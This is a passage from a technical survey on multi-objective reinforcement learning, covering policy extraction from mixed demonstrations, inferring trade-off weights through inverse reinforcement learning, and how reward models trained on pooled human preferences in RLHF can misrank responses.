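Thakar and colleagues use rewards this way to extract new policies from specialists' stored experience. Each stored action gets a weight of exp(advantage/β), where the advantage estimates how much better the action is than the new policy's choice under the desired trade-off. Suppose the stored actions in the three-action example are 45% A, 45% B and 10% C, with c = 5/6, equal weights on the objectives and β = 0.1. Each C counts 28 times as much as an A or a B. The weighted clone plays C 76% of the time and earns about 0.75 per step on each objective, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary clone. It is still dominated because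 it sometimes plays A and B, but a smaller β brings it closer to the Pareto front. Weighting can't produce C if the stored experience doesn't include it.

*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced D4MORL, a set of recordings of simulated robots, to study such problems. Each run comes with the weights its demonstrator gave to the objectives. Half of the runs come from experts and half from "amateurs", the same experts with their actions randomly disturbed 65% of the time. The experts' runs typically dominate the amateurs'.

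Telling the learner the weights makes a large difference. On the expert recordings of the Ant robot, a clone that received the weights reached a hypervolume of 4.88 million, compared with 0.84 million for one that didn't. This gap overstates the harm from pooling, since a clone without weights is a single policy and covers only one point of the front. Zhu and colleagues' best method, which also takes a target return for each objective as input, reached 6.41 million.

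People rarely record the weights they had in mind, so Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) train without those weights in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their method maximizes the estimated return for the user's weights, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. The penalty keeps the policy away from actions whose value cannot be estimated from the data, but it also pulls the policy towards the actions of demonstrators with other priorities. When they trained one policy for each of two opposite objectives on all the data, the two policies earned very similar returns and both did worse than the demonstrators.

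One of their remedies is to estimate each demonstrator's weights from the run's returns and leave out runs whose weights are too far from the user's. For example, a run that earns (8, 2) gets estimated weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The estimate is crude because it depends on the units of the objectives. It also gives the same weights to a dominated run that earns (4, 1), so the filter separates runs by priorities but not by quality. The other remedy is to use a more expressive model, such as a diffusion model, to represent the varied behaviour in the data.

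The next table shows their hypervolumes on the amateur recordings. The units differ between tasks.

| Task | Amateurs | Clone given the weights | Best method of Zhu and colleagues, given the weights | Diffusion version of Lin and colleagues, not given them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.61 | 3.39 | 5.81 | 6.15 |
| Cheetah | 5.68 | 5.42 | 5.74 | 5.72 |
| Hopper | 1.97 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.88 |
| Swimmer | 2.11 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 3.11 |
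| Walker | 4.99 | 3.67 | 4.93 | 4.97 |

The last method beats the demonstrators on three of the five tasks and nearly matches them on Walker. It is not purely offline, because it uses 30 trial runs for each set of weights to decide how closely to follow the recordings. On Swimmer, even the clone beats the amateurs. The amateurs' errors are random, so fitting an average action probably cancels many of them. Demonstrators who made the same mistake every time would be harder to improve on, and a clone would repeat their mistake.

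Yang and colleagues use the best runs in the data for the final stage of training. They point out that a run can be undominated in a dataset but not close to the true Pareto front. If outcomes are partly random, choosing the best runs also favours lucky runs over good policies.

Recordings may also omit some trade-offs. *MODULI* (2024) addresses this with a diffusion model that plans whole runs and an extra component that learns how behaviour changes with the weights, so it can extrapolate beyond the recorded range. Users may not know their own weights either. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) let them provide a few demonstrations of the behaviour they want in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, and the system infers a suitable trade-off from those. It can also infer safety limits from safe demonstrations, even if nobody has stated the limits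 as numbers.

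## What do demonstrations reveal about the trade-off behind them?

A portfolio manager may want profit to count for more than risk but be unable to say whether profit's weight should be 0.7 or 0.8. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) use this example in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* to argue for inferring the weights from the manager's actions. If demonstrators can randomize and their policies are undominated, each policy maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights. Many different weights usually fit the same policy, so a demonstration narrows the range of possible weights but doesn't determine their exact values.

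### The cone of weights behind a policy

The weights that could have produced a policy π are those under which no allowed policy scores higher:

W(π) = { w ≥ 0 : w·J(π) ≥ w·J(π′) for every π′ ∈ Π }

Each rival policy adds one linear inequality on the weights. These inequalities still hold when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number, so W(π) is a cone. With two objectives and weights that add up to 1, the cone becomes an interval for the weight w on the first objective. The table gives these intervals for the three-action example.

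| Observed behaviour | Weights that fit at c = 5/6 | Weights that fit at c = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| always A | at least 5/6 | at least 1/2 |
| always C | 1/6 to 5/6 | none |
| mixes A and C | exactly 5/6 | none |
| mixes A and B | none | exactly 1/2 |

At c = 5/6, someone who always plays A rejects a very good compromise, so they must care a lot about the first objective. At c = 1/3, C is so poor that we learn nothing from its rejection, only from the preference for A over B. "None" means that no weighted sum explains the behaviour. Someone who always plays C at c = 1/3 may be unwilling to randomize and care about whichever objective does worst.

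A policy whose return lies in the middle of an edge is optimal only if the two ends tie. This determines the weights exactly when there are two objectives, but leaves some freedom when there are three. For example, if three actions earn (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), mixing only the first two shows that their weights are equal and that the third weight is no larger, while mixing all three shows that all the weights are equal. In general, with d objectives, a return in the middle of a k-dimensional face leaves d − 1 − k degrees of freedom in the weights.

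Exact inferences are sensitive to mistakes, though. Someone with a weight of 0.95 who plays C once by accident will seem to have a weight of exactly 5/6. The inferred weight also depends on the units. If the units of the first objective were half as large, A would earn (2, 0) and C would earn (5/3, 5/6), so always playing A would imply a weight of at least 5/7.

Choices from a continuous range can reveal more. In the earlier example of a driver whose speed v earns (v, 1 − v²), the best speed for a weight w is w/(2(1 − w)), up to the limit of 1. A driver who picks 0.5 therefore has a weight of 1/2, but one who drives at the limit could have any weight from 2/3 upwards.

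### Known objectives, unknown weights

If the rewards are known, a learner can compute the cone of weights directly. Lu and colleagues describe an early method for this, Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration, which keeps only the weights consistent with every action the demonstrator takes.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for weights whose best policy earns the same return vector as the demonstrator. One version, by Takayama and Arai, adjusts the weights step by step. It finds the best policy for the current weights, compares its return μ with the demonstrator's return μᴱ, and multiplies each weight wᵢ by

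β^(μᴱᵢ − μᵢ), where β = 1 + √(2 ln d / N)

for d objectives and N planned rounds. Suppose the demonstrator always plays A at c = 5/6, the method starts from equal weights, and N = 100, so that β ≈ 1.118. The learner first plays C, which earns too little on the first objective and too much on the second. Each round multiplies the ratio of the two weights by β, and after 15 rounds the weight on the first objective reaches 0.84. The learner then plays A, the returns match and the weights stop changing. The method would stop there even if the demonstrator's true weight were 0.99.

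Methods like this need a newly trained agent in every round. Lu and colleagues do the training in advance:

1. Train an agent that takes the weights as an input.
2. Run it with weights from a fine grid and record its behaviour. Half of the recordings are deliberately imperfect, with actions drawn at random from the best few.
3. Train a neural network to predict the weights from the total rewards in a recording.

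They compared this with Takayama and Arai's method and with the projection method, which tries random weights. The error is the squared difference between the total rewards earned under the inferred weights and under the true weights.

| Task | Objectives | Time saved against projection / Takayama and Arai | Error reduction against projection / Takayama and Arai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 95% / 88% | not measured |
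| Traffic | 5 | 88% / 68% | 95% / 98% |
| Item Gathering | 6 | 82% / 50% | 75% / 75% |

In Deep Sea Treasure, the network always inferred weights in the right cone, which is what counted as a correct answer. The older methods did worst on treasures with small cones, where a slight error in the weights leads to a different treasure. The comparison favours the network, because the test demonstrations had the same half-and-half mix of good and imperfect behaviour as its training data.

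Lu and colleagues justify the network by a theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function from returns to weights. But when many weights lead to the same return, no function can recover the demonstrator's weights from the return alone. A network trained to minimize squared error instead predicts the average of the training weights that lead to that return. For a demonstrator who always plays A at c = 5/6, this average is 11/12 if the training weights were spread evenly. The average always lies in the cone because cones are convex, but its value depends on the training data.

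Mistakes can be informative if the learner knows how people make them. A common model assumes that a person plays action a with probability proportional to exp(w·r(a)/λ), where a larger λ means more random behaviour. At c = 5/6 and λ = 0.1, someone with a weight of 0.9 plays A 66% of the time and someone with a weight of 0.99 plays it 83% of the time, whereas a perfect maximizer with either weight would always play A. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) applies a similar idea to robots, using gradient descent from several starting points to find the weights that make a person's demonstration most likely. The extra precision depends on how accurate the model of mistakes is.

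### Unknown objectives

If the rewards are unknown as well as the trade-off, far more explanations fit the demonstrations. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since every policy is then optimal.

Less obvious changes move reward between time steps. In the earlier example, where the car can leave the motorway for good and γ = 0.9, suppose we add 1 to the reward for every step in town and subtract 9 from the reward for leaving the motorway. The extra rewards in town are worth 9 at the moment of leaving, so they cancel the penalty exactly and no policy's return changes. But the new reward describes a driver who likes being in town and dislikes taking the exit. If a learner used it on another road where the exit was blocked half the time, repeatedly trying to leave would seem about 8.2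 worse than it is.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a theorem that measures this freedom. It assumes an expert who follows the random-choice model above, extended to long-term returns. For any numbers v(s), one for each state, exactly one reward explains the policy π and gives the states those values:

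r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over the next states s′,

where T gives the transition probabilities. One expert therefore leaves as many free numbers as there are states.

A second expert with the same reward helps if the environment or the discount factor is different. Both experts' formulas must give the same reward, which yields one linear equation for each state-action pair, with 2|S| unknown values. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is known up to an added constant exactly when

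rank of the matrix with rows [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ] for all actions a = 2|S| − 1,

where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the two transition matrices for action a. The rank cannot be higher, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. With three experts, the required rank is 3|S| − 1 for a correspondingly larger matrix. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. In a grid with 100 cells, changing either the randomness of the movements or the discount factor was enough.

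If part of the state evolves independently of everything else, as the weather does, demonstrations can't fully identify the reward, however many experts provide them. A driver may love or hate rain, but driving doesn't change the weather, so we can't tell which from how they drive. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states and random productivity, identifying the reward required a matrix of rank 799, but its rank was only 552. Knowing the objectives can solve this problem. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and investment), they recovered the weights exactly.

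A learner who can choose the environments needs only a few to estimate w closely. In the three-action example, suppose someone prefers A to B, so that w is at least 1/2. Offering C at c = 3/4 shows whether w is above or below 3/4, and each further offer can halve the remaining interval. Ten offers narrow it to a width of about 0.0005. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly prove that the number of environments needed to find an unknown reward on d states to within ε grows only with log(d/ε).

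Even a fully known reward does not show which objectives it combines, because it is a single number for each state and action. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, give two pairs of objectives, to be minimized under the same constraints, that have the same undominated decisions. Apart from a misprinted coefficient, the second pair is 5f₁ + f₂ and 6f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the first pair. Someone with a weight of 0.5 on the first objective of the first pair therefore behaves like someone with a weight of 0.6 on the first objective of the second.

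A learner therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone which policies are dominated. Suppose it infers rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.83 for A, B and C. These rewards fit someone who gives the usual two objectives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for whom C is undominated at c = 5/6, but they also fit someone with a single objective, for whom A dominates C.

Gebken and Peitz (2019), in *Inverse multiobjective optimization*, look for objectives that would make a given set of decisions undominated. Without constraints, some non-negative weighted sum of the objectives' gradients must be zero at each such decision. If each objective is a linear combination of fixed functions, such as powers of the decision variables, this condition becomes a system of linear equations. Any multiple of a solution is also a solution, so the scale remains unknown here too.

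### Demonstrations from several people

The theorem about two experts applies only if they share the same reward. If their priorities differ, a learner that assumes a shared reward may infer one that describes neither expert.

Dong and Zeng illustrate this with people who want to keep two costs low. The possible decisions fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2), and the decisions on the two edges that meet at (0, 0) are undominated. Suppose the observed decisions are spread evenly over the outer halves of these edges. Their average, (0.375, 0.375), lies inside the triangle, so it is optimal only if both costs have zero weight. If the learner is restricted to decisions on the boundary, the nearest one to this average is (0.5, 0.5), which is optimal only for someone who wants to maximize both costs.

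One set of weights explains the pooled behaviour only if it lies in every expert's cone. This is the common-weights condition, and it is also when pooled cloning is safe. At c = 5/6, the cones of the experts who play A and B don't overlap. If the learner attributes the conflict to mistakes and the experts supply equal amounts of data, its best estimate of the weight is 1/2 for any fixed λ. If it also fits λ, the best explanation is one person who chooses among all three actions at random.

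If the learner knows the objectives, the estimate of 1/2 at least leads to C, an undominated policy. A learner that doesn't know them would again rank C last because nobody plays it, although both experts rank it second.

A weight that fits every expert may not be the true weight of any of them. At c = 1/3, the two experts' cones meet at exactly 1/2, so the learner would report that weight with complete precision even if the true weights were 0.95 and 0.05.

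Dong and Zeng infer a distribution of weights. Their method samples many weight vectors, computes the best decision for each, and matches every observed decision to the nearest computed one. It then adjusts its estimate of the shared objectives to reduce the distances between observed and computed decisions. People matched to the same weights form a group, and the group's size gives an estimate of how common that trade-off is. *Inverse Multiobjective Optimization Through Online Learning* (2020) extends this approach to decisions that arrive one at a time.

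Dong and Zeng prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones if the data are noise-free, no other candidate objectives explain the decisions, and different weights always lead to different decisions. The last condition fails in every finite decision process, because each undominated corner of the set of achievable returns is optimal for a range of weights.

Demonstrations that reflect different trade-offs may come from several people or from one person whose priorities change, such as a driver who hurries only on weekdays. *Learning What Matters Now* drops the usual assumption of fixed weights and has the agent keep a probabilistic estimate of them, which it updates as circumstances change.

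### What can be copied while the weights stay unknown?

In the same environment, a learner can copy an undominated expert without knowing the weights or even the objectives, which is why the separate clones of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues need neither. Matching the expert's return vector is also enough. Kitaoka (2023) proves in *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* that one form of inverse reinforcement learning achieves this in finitely many steps.

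In a new environment, the exact weights can matter. Suppose an expert always plays A at c = 5/6, and a new action D = (0.9, 0.9) becomes available. A learner that inferred a weight of 0.84 will switch to D, while one that inferred 11/12 will stay with A, although both reproduced the demonstrations perfectly. A learner can safely play a policy that is optimal for every weight in the cone, as A would be if D earned at most 5/6 on each objective. If there is no such policy, the learner can mix actions to limit its worst-case loss. Always playing A could lose up to 0.067 per step and always playing D up to 0.1, but playing A 60% of the time and D 40% reduces the maximum expected loss to 0.04.

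Rolland and colleagues give a matching condition for unknown rewards. Experience transfers if observing another expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a windy grid with 400 states, the learner could never identify the reward because the wind is independent of the agent. But after observing four experts under different wind patterns, it could find the best policy for any other pattern.

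With several experts, a learner can infer each one's reward separately and treat these rewards as the objectives. Suppose every expert puts positive weight on every original objective. Then a policy that is undominated for the experts' rewards is also undominated for the original objectives, because any policy that dominated it on the original objectives would score higher with every expert. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) use a related approach to combine demonstrations of different social norms. Their agent keeps a distribution over the weights on the inferred rewards and refines it by interacting with people.

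As with Pareto inverse reinforcement learning, errors about undemonstrated actions can make the result wrong. The approach can also miss part of the Pareto front. At c = 5/6, for example, two experts with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the first objective both prefer C to A. A would then look dominated, although someone with a weight of 0.9 would choose it.

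## What happens when people's conflicting preferences train one model?

Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function to many of these choices and then train the model to produce responses that score highly on it. When annotators have different priorities, a single reward function has to merge them, much as pooled cloning merges experts.

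### How comparisons become a reward

The usual method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response a has a reward r(a) and an annotator prefers a to b with probability

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Equal rewards give even odds, and an advantage of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimizing

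Σ log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))).

The developers then train the model to maximize this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the best policy for a single request as π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(βr(a)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

### Comparisons that hide the compromise

In the three-action example, suppose half of the annotators (group 1) care only about the first objective and the other half (group 2) only about the second. Each annotator always picks the action that is better on their own objective.

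| Pair | Group 1 picks | Group 2 picks | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | tie |
| A or C | A | C | tie |
| B or C | C | B | tie |

The table is the same for every c strictly between 0 and 1, so we cannot tell from the data whether C is a good compromise (c = 5/6) or a poor one (c = 1/3). All three learned rewards are equal, so training leaves the original model unchanged. If that model picks among the three actions at random, it earns (1 + c)/3 on each objective. At c = 5/6 that is 0.61, and C dominates it by earning 0.83 on each. At c = 1/3 it is 0.44, and a coin toss between A and B dominates it by earning 0.5 on each.

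If group 1 makes up 60% of the annotators, the reward ranks A first, C second and B last, again for every c. With a weak enough penalty, the model then nearly always plays A, even at c = 0.99, where switching to C would leave group 1 almost as well off and give group 2 almost everything it wants. A is undominated, so a test for domination would not detect the problem.

The cause is the assumption that annotators choose with perfect consistency, so their choices don't show how strongly they prefer one response to another. Suppose instead that each group follows the Bradley-Terry model with its own objective as the reward. Group 1 then picks A over C with probability σ(1 − c), and group 2 does so with probability σ(−c). With equal groups, C wins 58% of its comparisons at c = 5/6 and 46% at c = 1/3, so the learned reward ranks C correctly. This works because the two groups mirror each other.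 Halpern and colleagues point out that pooled choices do not generally reveal which response has the higher average reward, unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage.

Comparing longer runs would also help. Without discounting, playing A and then B earns (1, 1), and playing C twice earns (2c, 2c). Everybody prefers playing C twice when c = 5/6 and playing A and then B when c = 1/3.

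The problem remains even without a reward. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to win as many comparisons as possible against whichever policy does best against it. In the example with equal groups and consistent choices, every policy wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other, so every policy is a solution.

Collecting more answers from each person partly helps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild conditions, to distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, while one comparison is not. In the example, two answers from each person would show that the people who pick A over C also pick C over B, which would reveal the two groups but not the value of c.

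### What a pooled reward measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on people's pooled preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, a score used in voting. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn response, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any value.

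The proof is short. At the best-fitting rewards, the derivative of the loss with respect to each r(a) is zero. This means that the average of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all responses b equals the Borda count of a. The average rises with r(a), so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher reward. (The original theorem adds a small penalty on large rewards, which does not change the ranking.)

Borda counts don't reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose reading about the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 points but wins only 20% of comparisons against leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

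Borda counts also depend on which other responses are in the data. Suppose we add C′, a slightly worse copy of C that everybody ranks just below C. With equal groups, C now wins half of its comparisons with A and B and all of those with C′, for an average of 2/3. A and B still average 1/2. C gets the highest reward at both c = 5/6 and c = 1/3, only because the data include a worse copy of it. If group 1 makes up 60%, C still averages 2/3 and overtakes A, which averages 0.6.

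Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Its guarantee assumes that choice probabilities change gradually between similar responses, so it doesn't cover annotators who always notice that C′ is slightly worse.

Some developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of responses before fitting the reward. The reward then ranks responses by how many majority votes they win, and a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

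### When a reward ranks a unanimous favourite lower

The Pareto axiom for reward learning requires that if every annotator prefers a to b, then a gets the higher reward. Borda counts satisfy it, because anyone who ranks a above b also ranks a above everything they rank below b. But a real reward model computes all rewards from features of the responses with one set of parameters, so training cannot set each reward independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that a linear reward trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, or most other convex losses, can violate the axiom even if each annotator's own preferences are linear in the same features.

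The following example simplifies a construction from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Two thirds of the annotators care only about helpfulness and one third only about harmlessness. They compare every pair of these four responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.006 |
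| R | 1 | −2 | 0.50 |
| S | 4 | −5 | 0.87 |

Every annotator prefers Q to P, but the best-fitting linear reward ranks Q lower. Its weights are about −0.25 on helpfulness and −0.37 on harmlessness. The annotators disagree about every other pair: two-thirds prefer S to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P and to Q. Fitting these majorities requires rewards of roughly 0.9 for S and 0.5 for R, and only negative weights produce both. The comparison between Q and P has little effect on the fit because their features are so similar that the loss barely changes when the reward ranks them wrongly.

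The error becomes large on new responses. A response that scores 1 on both features would get a reward of −0.62, although everybody would prefer it to P. A model trained on this reward would become less helpful and more harmful whenever it could do both at once.

The failure occurs only when the reward is restricted and something limits the size of its parameters. Here disagreement limits them, because a large reward difference on a disputed pair adds a large loss from the annotators who preferred the other option. Hollender and Kraiczy show that an explicit limit on the parameters can cause the same failure with a single annotator.

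Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof by Ge and colleagues gives the majority incorrect weights. With the stated weights, (1, 1), the majority would rank the crucial pair the other way. Giving the second feature a larger weight repairs the proof.

### Do richer rewards or better data help?

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the axiom can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width from two up. Their proof for polynomials uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses for degree k, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. They choose the data after the model, so the result doesn't show that a flexible model will fail on any particular dataset.

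Richer features can also expose preferences that no reward fits. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Each of these results requires a reward difference of log 2, but differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so no reward fits all three. Features that do not distinguish x from z would hide the cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into a part due to responses the model cannot distinguish and a part due to preferences that no reward can rank. Richer features reduce the first part and tend to increase the second. In the paper's experiments, which included three real datasets, the total was often lowest for an intermediate number of features.

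Better data can restore the Pareto axiom for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for an idealized case in which the difference between the two responses' features always has the same length and is equally likely to point in any direction. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the reason is simple. Let u be the difference in features, θ the reward's weights, and s = 1 if an annotator likes the change u and −1 otherwise. The loss for this comparison is

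log(1 + exp(−s θ·u)) = log(2 cosh(θ·u/2)) − s θ·u/2.

When averaged over all directions u, the first term depends only on the length of θ, and the second is proportional to −θ·v, where v is the annotator's weight vector scaled to length 1. The best θ therefore points along the average of the annotators' scaled vectors. Any change they all like also raises the fitted reward. With the annotators from the example, both weights would be positive, in the ratio 2 to 1. The fitted reward can still go against what a majority of annotators prefer in this setting.

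Other remedies change the method instead of the data. Ge and colleagues fill the ranking from the top. For each place, they consider the responses that some linear reward can put there without violating a unanimous preference, and choose the one with the most majority wins. This always satisfies the axiom if each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and add a correction to each response's reward, keeping the corrections as small as possible. The corrections don't carry over to new responses, so only the linear part is usable in practice. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, a version designed for this purpose violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry reward, so most of the violations remained.

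### Letting annotators answer "incomparable"

An annotator who cares about both speed and safety may be unable to choose between a fast run and a safe one. Developers commonly discard such cases, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, use them as evidence of conflict between objectives. Their annotator can answer that the first run is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable.

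Let δᵢ be the first run's advantage on objective i. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- first better: ½ Σ δᵢ
- second better: −½ Σ δᵢ
- equally good: α
- incomparable: κD + β, where D = √( Σ (δᵢ − δ̄)² ) and δ̄ is the average advantage.

D is large when the advantages differ a lot between objectives, and κ measures how sensitive the annotator is to such conflict. The table shows the model's results for the three constant policies at γ = 0.9, with α = 1, β = 0 and κ = 0.5.

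| Pair | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| C and A, c = 5/6 | 43% | 0.1% | 4% | 53% |
| C and A, c = 1/3 | 0.4% | 12% | 6% | 81% |

These answers distinguish a good compromise from a poor one only because the annotator sometimes states a preference when neither run dominates. An annotator who applied domination strictly would call all three pairs incomparable for every c, so the answers would again give the learner no information about c.

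Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no suitable model of the four answers has a convex loss. Convex losses are easy to minimize because every local minimum is a global one. A suitable model must make "equally good" the most likely answer when all advantages are zero, and "incomparable" the most likely when large advantages on some objectives come with equally large disadvantages on others. Suppose the loss, −log of each answer's probability, were convex, and consider advantages of (x, −x) as x runs from −∞ to ∞.

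1. "Incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss is finite. A convex function with finite limits at both ends is constant, so this probability, p, is the same for every x.
2. At x = 0, "equally good" is likelier than p. Two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so p is below 1/2.
3. If "equally good" kept a positive probability at one end, convexity would make that its highest value anywhere on the line. But its value there is below p, and at x = 0 it is above p. So its probability must fall to zero at both ends.
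4. At each end, the two preference answers then share the remaining 1 − p, which is more than 1/2. Each has less than p, so each has a positive share and, by the argument in step 1, a constant probability.
5. "Equally good" must then be constant too, and therefore zero everywhere, which contradicts step 2.

Training can therefore stop at a poor local minimum. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error, but part of the bound is proportional to how often annotators answer "incomparable" and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the global minimum, when there is one, by solving a finite number of convex problems. Whether an efficient procedure exists for three objectives is still an open question.

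The guarantees assume that the number of objectives is known, that utilities are linear in known features and that the comparisons are varied enough. Even a learner that knew the answer probabilities exactly could recover only the sum of the objectives and their spread D, up to an unknown scale. With two objectives, that is enough to determine both, except for which is which and the scale of their difference. If the learner then fixes κ at or above its true value, any policy that maximizes a positively weighted sum of the learned objectives is Pareto-optimal for the true ones.

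But the learner may miss part of the front. If it sets κ to twice the true value, the learned objectives differ by only half as much as the true ones. Varying the learned weight from 0 to 1 then covers true weights only from 1/4 to 3/4. When c = 5/6, C is best at every weight in that range, so the learner would find C and miss A and B.

With three objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. One learned objective might be −1/3 of the first true objective plus 2/3 of each of the others, and a policy that maximized it alone would score higher by doing worse on the first. The guarantee of Pareto optimality therefore covers only weight vectors within about 0.41 of equal weights, which includes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) but not (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Outside this range, some other policy may be better on all three objectives, by up to a quarter of the largest objective's range. The range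 of covered weights shrinks as objectives are added, to a distance of 0.22 for five.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward

Pooled preference data can combine answers to different questions as well as answers from different people. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half separately and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

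| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version predicts a range of scores for each response and uses the score at the 1st percentile, which penalizes responses that are good by one standard and bad by the other. The improvement comes from using this low score, since the same model without it preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time.

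A developer who knows which question each annotator answered can train a separate reward model for each objective. This prevents the objectives from cancelling out, but if annotators always rank the actions the same way, their choices still don't reveal how much better one action is than another. In the three-action example, group 1 always ranks A above C and C above B. A Bradley-Terry model with a small penalty on large rewards puts C exactly halfway between A and B, as if c were 1/2, whatever c's true value is.

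### Serving different weights with language models

With one reward per objective, developers have three main ways to offer different trade-offs:

- They can train a separate model on the weighted sum for each weight vector.
- They can train one specialist per objective and merge them. Rewarded Soups averages the specialists' parameters, and other methods average their scores for the next word. Bone Soups, according to *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), improves the result by training the specialists on combinations of rewards.
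- They can train a single model that takes the weights as an input. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that put the weights in the prompt from methods that build them into the model's parameters.

Merging can find compromises that pooled cloning misses. Suppose c = 5/6, the original model plays the three actions equally often and β = 10. A specialist for the first objective plays A 84% of the time and C 16%. A specialist for the second plays B and C in the same proportions. By the formula for π above, averaging the logarithms of their probabilities gives exactly the best policy for the averaged reward. This policy plays C 93% of the time. Each specialist keeps some probability on C because C earns nearly as much reward on that specialist's objective as the best action does, and the merged policy reflects this. For language models, averaging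 parameters or next-word scores only approximates this result.

The published comparisons are encouraging but limited. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a better Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness than weighted-sum training and Rewarded Soups produced. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) report that their method outperformed the methods they compared it with on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters.

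*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) adjusts the proportions of training data for a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, judged on five criteria. It reports a hypervolume of 0.0247, against 0.0000166 and 0.0000007 for two older methods. Hypervolume multiplies the gains on all five criteria, so being about 4 or 8 times better on each would be enough to produce these ratios of about 1,500 and 35,000, respectively.

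### Are these true Pareto fronts?

The "Pareto fronts" in these studies are the best points that the methods found. A plotted front usually comes from a handful of weight vectors. For example, *One Model for All* (2026) uses five for its weighted-sum baseline. It also measures performance with reward models instead of human judges, so a policy on its front may be dominated by another when people judge them.

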